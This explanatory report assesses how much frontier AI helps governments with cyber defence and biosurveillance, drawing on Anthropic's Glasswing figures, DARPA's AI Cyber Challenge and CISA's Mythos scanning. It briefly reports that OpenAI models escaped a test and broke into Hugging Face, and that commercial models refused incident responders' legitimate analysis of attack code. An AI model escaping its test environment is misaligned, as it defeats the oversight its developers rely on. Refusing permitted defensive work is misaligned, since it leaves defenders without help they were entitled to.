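# How much protection governments gain from frontier AI in cyber defence and biosecurity

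## What is the case for giving governments frontier AI for defence?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can draft a letter, write a program or interpret laboratory data, and in 2026 the best of these models also began to rival human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic argue that democratic governments should have these models for their own defence. They say the models can help repair software, make sense of attacks and catch epidemics early, provided that governments act before hostile states or criminals use the same abilities against them.

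### Software flaws, outbreaks and the agencies that deal with them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and it is called a zero-day if the software's developer does not yet know about it. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses the vulnerability to break in or cause damage. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, had a vulnerability for 27 years that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to the machine. A patch now exists, but it protects only the machines on which someone has installed it. The others are arguably worse off than before, because attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw.

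After a flaw is found, somebody has to triage it, which means checking whether it is real and how serious it is. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer privately and allows time for a patch before publishing anything. Defenders also depend on threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and their targets that helps others detect or stop them. Defenders now have less time for all of this. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a doctrine paper whose co-authors include senior Estonian cyber officials, write that the gap between a flaw becoming public and someone exploiting it has shrunk from months to days, and in some cases to hours.

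Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data, such as hospital visits, laboratory results or sewage samples, to detect outbreaks of disease. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Detection has to lead to a response, usually a medical countermeasure, meaning a vaccine, drug or diagnostic test used against a biological threat.

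Two US agencies come up repeatedly in the cyber debate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and essential services such as water and power. It published a new strategy in October 2026 while still recovering from major workforce cuts, according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) protects national-security systems and also spies on foreign ones, so it can use a zero-day both to fix the systems it protects and to break into foreign ones.

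### Who makes the argument

OpenAI has written the most on the subject. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) argues that advanced cyber capability will almost certainly spread around the world, so what matters is whether democracies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. The company proposes "controlled acceleration", in which vetted defenders, including federal, state and local governments, get strong models quickly, under monitoring. It rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the models to a few selected organisations.

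OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a blueprint from October 2026, restates this as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI favours the defence. Besides accepting access, the blueprint says, governments should require AI developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control, and should help to modernise old defences. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* applies the same policy of equipping "responsible defenders" to biology, and promises that it will bring earlier detection of threats and faster countermeasures.

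OpenAI has money and reputation at stake here. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion, much of it as subsidised access to its own cyber product, Daybreak, which the company wants used within six months. Some of those users may become paying customers. OpenAI was also under scrutiny when it made the pledge, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) noted, because in July its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In biology, the Miami Herald relayed reports that OpenAI had invested $30 million in Valthos, a threat-detection start-up, and $15 million in Red Queen Bio, which works on biological risk.

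Anthropic's version is Project Glasswing, which it launched in April 2026 to let selected organisations search their software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release. Its stated reason was that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic are technology companies, a bank and the Linux Foundation, and none is a government agency. Anthropic asks governments to help the United States and its allies keep a "decisive lead" in AI, and to assess and reduce the risks to national security. An American lead also suits Anthropic as an American developer. The company offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) of input and $125 per million of output. In April the NSA was testing Mythos although the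 Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

The White House makes a different case from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its fact sheet on the national-security memorandum NSPM-11 of June 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, says that the most advanced AI should go to "America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". The benefits it lists are protecting troops, precise operations that spare civilians, and technological superiority over every adversary. It mentions cybersecurity only in a line about a separate executive order and does not mention pandemics. The government also wants control over the AI it uses, with several suppliers and no company able to switch off a system on which the military depends. Evidence that a model repairs software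 well is therefore good evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals, but much weaker evidence for the White House's.

### The five premises

None of these advocates sets the argument out step by step. For the conclusion to follow, though, five things have to be true:

1. Frontier models improve defensive work.
2. Governments can do defensive work that others cannot or will not do.
3. The work is finished before attackers have similar models.
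4. Governments use the access for defence.
5. The threats that the work reduces include catastrophic ones, and not only ordinary crime.

Defensive uplift is how much better a defender's results are with a model than they would be with the best alternative. The number of flaws found does not measure it. Suppose a ministry's security team finds 300 real flaws in a month with a frontier model, and would have found 200 with an older model and ordinary scanning tools. If the team has enough staff to repair only 50 a month either way, the uplift is zero unless the frontier model also helps it write patches or choose the 50 most dangerous flaws. Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes much the same point in *The Defender's Window*, where he calls merely producing more findings that need human checking an "anti-goal". OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* suggests better measures,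 including how many organisations are protected, how quickly they contain attacks and whether the fixes work.

The premise would be false if defenders with a frontier model did no better on such measures than defenders with the next best tool. The Hugging Face break-in casts some doubt on it. The company's responders used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than the usual days. But the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack code, so they used a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, uses the case to argue for giving verified defenders better access, and declares an interest as an executive at a company that sells AI planning software to military commands. The case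 supports that argument, but it also shows a defender getting a large benefit from AI without a frontier model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions more generally, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders cannot use AI in the same way that attackers can.

Whether governments themselves have to use the models is less clear. Companies write most of the software in question and can patch it themselves. If firms and volunteer maintainers, given the same access, repaired the same flaws just as fast, governments would not have to use the models. Much of the August open letter's request to governments is for money, coordination, shared threat intelligence and penalties for attackers. Only governments can provide some of these, and they are best placed to provide the rest, but an agency can do most of this work without running a frontier model. The case for direct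 access is stronger where governments are themselves the defenders, as they are for their own networks and for many water systems and public hospitals. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Saxe (2026) favours making the best closed models widely available, with monitoring and rapid response to abuse. If Saxe is right, governments need no special arrangement.

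The advocates' case for urgency rests on a head start, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a similar one. Brockman puts open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cyber capability. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise expects malicious actors to have models that find unknown flaws in the near term. Yet Anthropic said in its own announcement that defending the world's cyber infrastructure "might take years". If defenders have to finish all of that work before attackers catch up, the advocates' own figures suggest the head start is too short. The argument could still hold if defenders only need to fix the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used systems in that time. It would fail if patches for those flaws typically reached the machines that need them after attackers had caught up. The deadline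 is different for biosurveillance, because a detection network is never finished but has to be running before an outbreak starts.

The promise that governments will use the models defensively is hard to check from outside. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges that offensive and defensive cyber work overlap, and Anthropic says it discussed both the offensive and the defensive capabilities of Mythos with US officials. Evidence that agencies had used access granted for defence to build exploits for their own operations, or had kept newly found flaws secret instead of reporting them to developers, would count against the premise of defensive use. An agency could also use the models for both defence and offence, and the case for giving it access would then depend on how much the public's defences improved as a result.

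Catastrophic misuse here means deliberately using AI to cause mass casualties or the large-scale failure of essential services. Most of the harm that advocates can quantify comes from everyday crime. Anthropic cites a rough estimate that cybercrime costs $500 billion a year, and OpenAI points to the 15 million messages a month in which people ask ChatGPT whether something is a scam. Reducing cybercrime and scams would be valuable, but a fall in fraud is weak evidence that a long blackout has become less likely. Even the hostile campaigns that Raieste and colleagues discuss aim mostly to make a country look broken to its own citizens, and rarely to destroy it. The premise would fail if AI reduced everyday crime but the most capable attackers got through as before. Saxe thinks a skilled, well-funded team can already penetrate any organisation it wants using traditional techniques. If so, better-patched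 software would have to make a large difference to stop the attackers most able to cause a catastrophe.

It is widely accepted that biological threats could be catastrophic, but there is doubt about whether AI helps the defence enough. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI speeds up offence much more than defence, because help with laboratory work and biological design can improve at the pace of software while the physical infrastructure for defence cannot. A model that designed better vaccines would weaken their argument only if factories and clinics could deliver them in time.

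### Narrow access, broad deployment and the forms between

Narrow access is limited to named defensive tasks, users and systems. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how the company sponsors vetted developers who use its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, for work such as early detection and epidemiological modelling. Broad deployment makes AI generally available across military and intelligence agencies for any lawful purpose. The White House fact sheet favourably describes agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. These agreements are a step towards broad deployment.

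Trusted access programmes, in which a developer gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model for stated work, lie between the two. OpenAI's Daybreak has a Blue tier for common defensive tasks and a Red tier with specialised models for more sensitive ones. In August 2026 OpenAI added a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model that refuses fewer cyber requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By September Daybreak covered 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law-enforcement bodies. In April Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's tight restrictions with OpenAI's plans for wider access. Since October, however, Anthropic has run its own three-tier programme, which security teams can apply to join.

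Some defenders never use the model themselves. A small water utility may lack the staff to run one, so OpenAI plans to reach such users through security contractors, programmes that CISA supports and an information-sharing centre for state and local governments. A large institution can also use a model heavily for a limited purpose. NATO's communications agency arranges access for the alliance's core institutions, which have used up to 300 billion tokens in a month to help protect allied networks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The range of permitted purposes is therefore a better guide to how broad access is than the amount of use.

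Under its April plan, OpenAI can cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or remove access altogether when it detects abuse. The scheme's value as a safeguard depends largely on that power. But NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can, without prior approval, disable or degrade a system on which the military depends. A developer that accepted that condition would give up its main means of restricting a military user to defensive work.

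## How far do frontier models help find and repair software flaws?

The first premise is that frontier models improve defensive work. The evidence for it is strongest for finding software flaws and weaker for repairing them, at least in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude models to report 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects but knew of patches for only 629. Organisations that repair their own code have done much better with the same family of models.

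### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

The work begins with a model reading code and proposing a place where it might fail. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the makers of the Firefox browser built a harness, which is software that lets a model run programs and see the results, and had it direct the model to one file at a time. The prompt essentially told the model that the code contained a bug and asked for a test case that triggered it. The harness could then run the test and discard suspected bugs that it could not reproduce, which made the results usable. In earlier trials, models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only read the code and raised too many false alarms. People at Mozilla still help choose which files and functions the system searches.

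Someone then has to confirm the flaw independently. For the open-source software it scans, Anthropic uses six outside security firms, which reproduce each bug, judge its severity and write the report. This is slow, and of over 29,000 candidate flaws in October, people had reviewed only about 6,000 (Anthropic, 2026, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*). In response, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which a project's maintainers (the people who look after its code) can join for free. Its reports include proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). But they are sent without human review, so the maintainers now have to check them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*).

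A maintainer who receives a report has to decide whether the flaw matters in real use, write or approve a patch, and make sure that the patch breaks nothing else. A model can draft the patch, but Anthropic reported in May that the more severe flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Maintainers also receive reports from many other bug-hunters. According to the Atlantic Council, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, said that security reports to the project had doubled in a year.

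Finally, users have to install the patch, and models have done least to speed this up. The credit-rating company Moody's found that vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting took a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Security teams have the most reason to patch these flaws quickly, so ordinary ones probably take longer.

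### Anthropic's open-source dashboard

Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard for its open-source scans shows that its models had proposed 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 flaws, or 12.4% of those reported.

More than half of the reports skipped the outside review, so each total is not simply a subset of the one before. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to see everything, and 1,862 went through the review first. Roughly 4,100 confirmed findings have not gone out as reviewed reports. Some of those are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

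The dashboard's text from 22 May survives in a message on a mailing list that Openwall (2026) hosts, which makes a comparison possible.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

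The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number with no known patch tripled. Over those 164 days, the number of patches grew by about 23 a week and the number of reports by about 150. If Anthropic had stopped reporting flaws on 2 November, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog at 23 patches a week.

The true position is probably somewhat better. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic is likely to miss some of these fixes because it has to find them by scanning the project's code with Claude. Maintainers have also had little time to deal with the reports from September and October. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in May, when it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing a flaw, and it expected many more patches soon. Those 90 days ended long ago for everything it had reported by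 then. Even if all 532 patches since May had gone to those older reports, 967 of the 1,499 would still have no known patch, less any that Anthropic has since withdrawn or removed as duplicates.

Some reports are wrong. The dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates as well as bugs that maintainers will not fix. The programme gives priority to findings that look severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest. It also does not cover the 3,225 reports sent without review. In October Anthropic put the number of unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000, but it then found that many of its reports described the same bugs and stopped counting the duplicates.

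Anthropic sent 45 reports of suspected flaws to Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. Stenberg had to do the work of rejecting the 19. However, curl is only one project, and it is unusually well tested, so a search is bound to find fewer serious flaws there.

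Maintainers also tend to rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026) calculated in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, as of September, among findings rated by both, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3%. The outside firms agree with Claude much more often, giving exactly the same rating in 88% of 1,868 cases. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have when it assesses a flaw. That is a fair explanation, but such rules often reflect how people actually use the software, which somebody deciding what to fix first needs to know.

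### VulnCheck's objections

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has checked Anthropic's figures since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 candidate findings and concludes that the result looks like "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair in one respect, because most of the candidates never reached a maintainer who could have fixed them.

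The figure of 217 patches comes from Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list with one entry for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger and the dashboard almost agree on the number of reports (5,083 and 5,087), but the dashboard lists 629 patches. In September the gap was smaller, with 202 patches in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Anthropic hides most details of a finding until its disclosure window closes, so fixes may not appear in the ledger until then. However, its notes on the dashboard do not explain the difference, and the company had not answered Poireault by the time of publication. Garrity has separately traced 442 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work, which suggests that 217 is too low. The objection to the mismatch still stands, because Anthropic publishes two very different numbers for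 what looks like the same thing.

VulnCheck has found evidence of attackers exploiting only two of those 442, so Garrity doubts that the flaws were ever very dangerous. But the number could also be low because defenders patched the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which is the purpose of the project.

A stronger criticism is that Anthropic reports flaws too slowly. By September the ledger showed 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog of candidate flaws at the pace of its first two months. The longer Anthropic takes to report a flaw, the more likely another researcher or an attacker is to find it.

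### Organisations that repair their own code

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with a typical 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025. Some of the bugs were old, including one that was 15 years old and another that was 20.

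A high rating at Mozilla means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug, not that anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla generally does not try to build one, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. Firefox also runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer, so an attacker usually has to exploit several flaws in sequence. The 271 fixes therefore made Firefox harder to attack, but they did not each close a separate way into a user's computer.

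Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for businesses, reported similar speed. They patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its launch, using Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available. The tool scans a company's code and proposes changes, which people review before they are applied, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*. Anthropic did not break the total down by severity or say how many customers took part, so the figures don't show how important the fixes were. Still, 700 a week is about thirty times the rate on the open-source dashboard.

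Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to ownership. A company that scans its own code does not have to write a report for outsiders, wait for a volunteer to read it or agree on a publication date. Its engineers already know what the code should do and can test a fix on their own systems, and a manager can take them off other work. Mozilla did this on a large scale, with more than 100 people contributing code and others sorting the findings, testing the fixes and managing releases. Few open-source projects could find that many people. The companies that use Claude Security often also run the software they are repairing, so they can both write and install a patch.

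### How good are AI-written patches?

If people are the bottleneck, models could write the patches. The largest public test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Each team's system had to find and repair flaws for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted flaws, most of them modelled on historical ones, in real open-source programs written in C and Java (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). A patch earned up to six points and proof of a flaw only two. The scoring gave fewer points for later submissions and penalised inaccurate ones.

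In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%), up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They patched 43, which is 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those they found. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for them. Patches took 45 minutes on average.

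DARPA publicised a cost of about $152 per task, but a single repair would have cost a good deal more. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw existed or a verdict on somebody else's bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure overstates the cost of a repair, because the teams duplicated one another's work and also looked for unplanted flaws.

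Zhang and colleagues also found that much of the challenge was not very hard. A standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, could find 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general coding tool running a model from early 2025, could correctly patch 33 when given an input that triggered each flaw. The ranking depended as much on reliability as on intelligence, and the winner built most of its lead after rival systems had stopped working. After the final, DARPA offered prizes to teams that used their systems on software in actual use. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

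It is difficult to judge whether a patch is correct. The usual automatic check is to rebuild the program, confirm that the crash no longer happens and run the project's existing tests. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes "plausible", because it may only hide the symptom, for instance by removing the function that crashed. In the AI Cyber Challenge material, Zhang and colleagues had two people review each patch from the tools they tested. Some patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

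Le, Shi and Xing (2026) measured the problem in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, using 112 historical bugs from 84 projects. For each bug, they had an extra test that the project's developers wrote when they originally fixed it. One example is a function in the programming language PHP that produces a list of numbers and crashed when it received certain mixed types of input. A cautious patch makes the function reject all mixed input. This stops the crash and passes the old tests, but the function then rejects the number 9.9 together with the text "0", which it is supposed to accept. The developers' patch still accepts that input.

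Le and colleagues found that under good conditions models could often stop the crash, but their patches seldom passed the developers' tests, and newer models were only slightly better. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is well behind the models of late 2026, so today's scores may be higher. A secure patch can also fail a developer's test because it changes a harmless detail of the program's behaviour, but a maintainer would need time to work out which failures are harmless.

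Models may be getting better at repairing software flaws in ways that automatic checks cannot detect. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) introduces Kumushi, a patching system that uses evidence from running the program to find the underlying defect before a model attempts a repair. On 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, automatic checks could not distinguish Kumushi's performance from that of a leading commercial coding tool. But when human experts compared the patches and had a preference, they usually chose Kumushi's, which more often repaired the underlying defect. For now, a cautious maintainer has good reason to read every AI-written patch before accepting it.

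### Removing whole classes of flaw

Models can also test defences that are already in place. When Mozilla's engineers read the logs of its search for flaws, they saw that the models had repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox using a method that human researchers had used in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block the whole method. The engineers wrote that they found this more rewarding than fixing further bugs.

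In October, Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for ways to reduce their attack surface, the part of a program that an attacker can reach. Claude flagged 493 issues (Constantin, 2026, *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*). The security researcher Halvar Flake commented that attack-surface reduction is "the one thing that reliably works". Maintainers still have to consider these proposals, which join the same queue as the bug reports.

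Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a form that a computer can check, that a program has some property on every permitted input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that many other programs build on. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

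The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which the researchers automatically converted into formal statements of what the code must never do. Claude then had to prove each statement for every input of up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Where the code contained a bug, Claude could not complete the proof until it had repaired the bug. In this way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML documents.

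This may be the most important defensive result of the year, because a checked proof does not need a human to go through it line by line. It solves the problem of false alarms for the property it covers. The proofs cover only memory errors in code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors that few servers or desktop computers use. They do not show that a program checks passwords correctly or keeps a secret. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof is only as good as its description of the program and of what the program should do. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing that description becomes the hard part, and it still takes people who understand the software.

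### How much depends on having the newest model?

None of these totals measures defensive uplift, and the security writer Bruce Schneier doubts that there is much. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the claim that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models "just not true", found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. A reader commented that nobody could be so sure without seeing those data. However, Schneier (2026) concluded in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* that the technology favours defenders, provided that they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

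Anthropic withholds details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger so that outsiders can later confirm that it has not rewritten the record. But outsiders cannot yet judge whether the hidden findings are any good, or run an older model on the same code to see what it would have found.

The closest comparison between models comes from Firefox. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 bugs in Firefox 148 and Mythos Preview found 271 in Firefox 150. The conditions were not equal, because Mozilla had built and improved its harness in the meantime, and it credits both the better models and the better technique. Its fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 a month in February and March, before the April surge. XBOW, a security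 company, compared models on its own test of attacks on websites and called Mythos a "significant step up over all existing models". Schneier's flat denial is hard to reconcile with this result, though XBOW tested attack and not repair.

Others have found serious flaws without Mythos. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced that model, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reported that an AI agent from the start-up Aisle had found three flaws in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Garrity adds that Aisle had supplied a fix for one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. Searching with an older model and a good harness is therefore a serious alternative, and any estimate of uplift has to use it as the baseline.

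The case for the newest model is even weaker for repair. Claude Security's customers made their 2,100 fixes with a model that anyone could buy. Maintainers with a backlog mostly need patches they can trust, and the developers' tests in Le and colleagues' study suggest that models do not yet produce them reliably.

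## What does a government add to the repair of software flaws?

Mozilla and the customers of Claude Security repaired their own code without any government running a model for them, so the case for giving governments frontier models has to rest on work that companies cannot do as well. Governments can scan their own code and classified systems, order their agencies to install patches by a deadline, coordinate reports across industries, and pay for maintenance that nobody else will fund. Of these, only scanning clearly requires an agency to run a frontier model itself. US agencies used Claude Mythos Preview to scan for flaws in 2026, but they do not appear to have published how many they fixed.

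### Scanning government code and classified systems

Anyone can search open-source software for flaws, but a company needs the government's permission to test a classified network or read code that an agency keeps private.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it was already briefing CISA and the Commerce Department on the model's risks and benefits, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, which helps power companies and banks defend their networks, did not have the model. It also reported that more than 40 companies and organisations had it and that the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, was using it. Axios relied on two unnamed sources and could not establish whether upheaval at CISA was the reason it lacked access.

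In early June, senior officials were discussing whether CISA should use Mythos to scan other agencies' networks, according to three unnamed sources in Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Technology chiefs at the agencies complained that the White House's cyber office had told them little about the model, and they were asking companies instead. CISA received full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, according to a US official and a second person in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The official added that the White House had not yet set clear rules for how CISA should use the model.

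Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, could prevent such delays. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Under such a framework, CISA might have had Mythos before the companies did.

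On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, published by KIRO 7 as *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in the same time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

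If Warner's version is right, the test exposed an urgent problem that outsiders could not have found. If the official's version is right, the test may have produced only a list of flaws that an attacker might struggle to reach, since classified networks usually have no direct connection to the public internet. Neither account covers how many flaws there were, how severe they were, or whether anyone has fixed them.

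CISA's own scanning is almost as poorly documented. Reuters reported on 6 July that CISA was searching government code with Mythos, citing three unnamed people, as recounted in Stanciuc (2026), *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026) describes the work as part of a pilot. According to CPO Magazine's *Inside Sources Claim CISA is Using Mythos to Find Security Vulnerabilities*, a CISA team that tests other agencies' defences had already found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, but the sources did not say in detail whose code it had searched.

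Bronwen Aker, an analyst at the security company Black Hills Information Security, asked whether the government had written the code itself or bought it from contractors and vendors. The answer affects how much the scanning achieved, because an agency can patch code that its own staff maintain but has to report flaws in a vendor's code and wait like any other customer. The vendor's patch may then protect its other customers too.

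It is also unclear how much the scanning depended on Mythos. In June more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They were opposing restrictions on Anthropic's newer models, so they had a reason to play down how special the models were. But many of them said they regularly used other models for security audits, and CISA could presumably have started with one of those in April. Without a comparison of Mythos and other models on the same government code, nobody can say how much Mythos helped the defenders.

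### Patching by order

CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey. Since 2021 it has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and it gives agencies a deadline for dealing with each one, usually two or three weeks. One deadline, in October 2026, was for a flaw in PHP, which many websites use. CISA can set a deadline without AI, but it needs evidence that attackers are using the flaw, a fix that works and the legal power to require agencies to apply it.

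Government deadlines speed up patch installation, the step that AI models have helped least. Moody's found that exploited flaws took a median of 87 days to patch, so an agency that met a three-week deadline would be exposed for about a quarter of that time. The benefit depends on how many agencies comply.

Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to speed up the defence of civilian systems. It also told CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". CISA released a directive on 10 June, according to Washington Technology. CISA's directives do not cover the Pentagon's networks or national-security systems, which the order deals with separately. They do not bind private companies either, so a privately owned water utility does not have to meet CISA's deadlines.

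More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. On 14 July Microsoft released fixes for 622 vulnerabilities, 62 of which it rated critical (Ullrich, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*). Attackers had already exploited two of the 622, and an agency that installed the fixes in no particular order might reach those two last. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a briefing from the law firm Wiley, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization" as AI systems find more flaws.

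### How Gold Eagle handles a report

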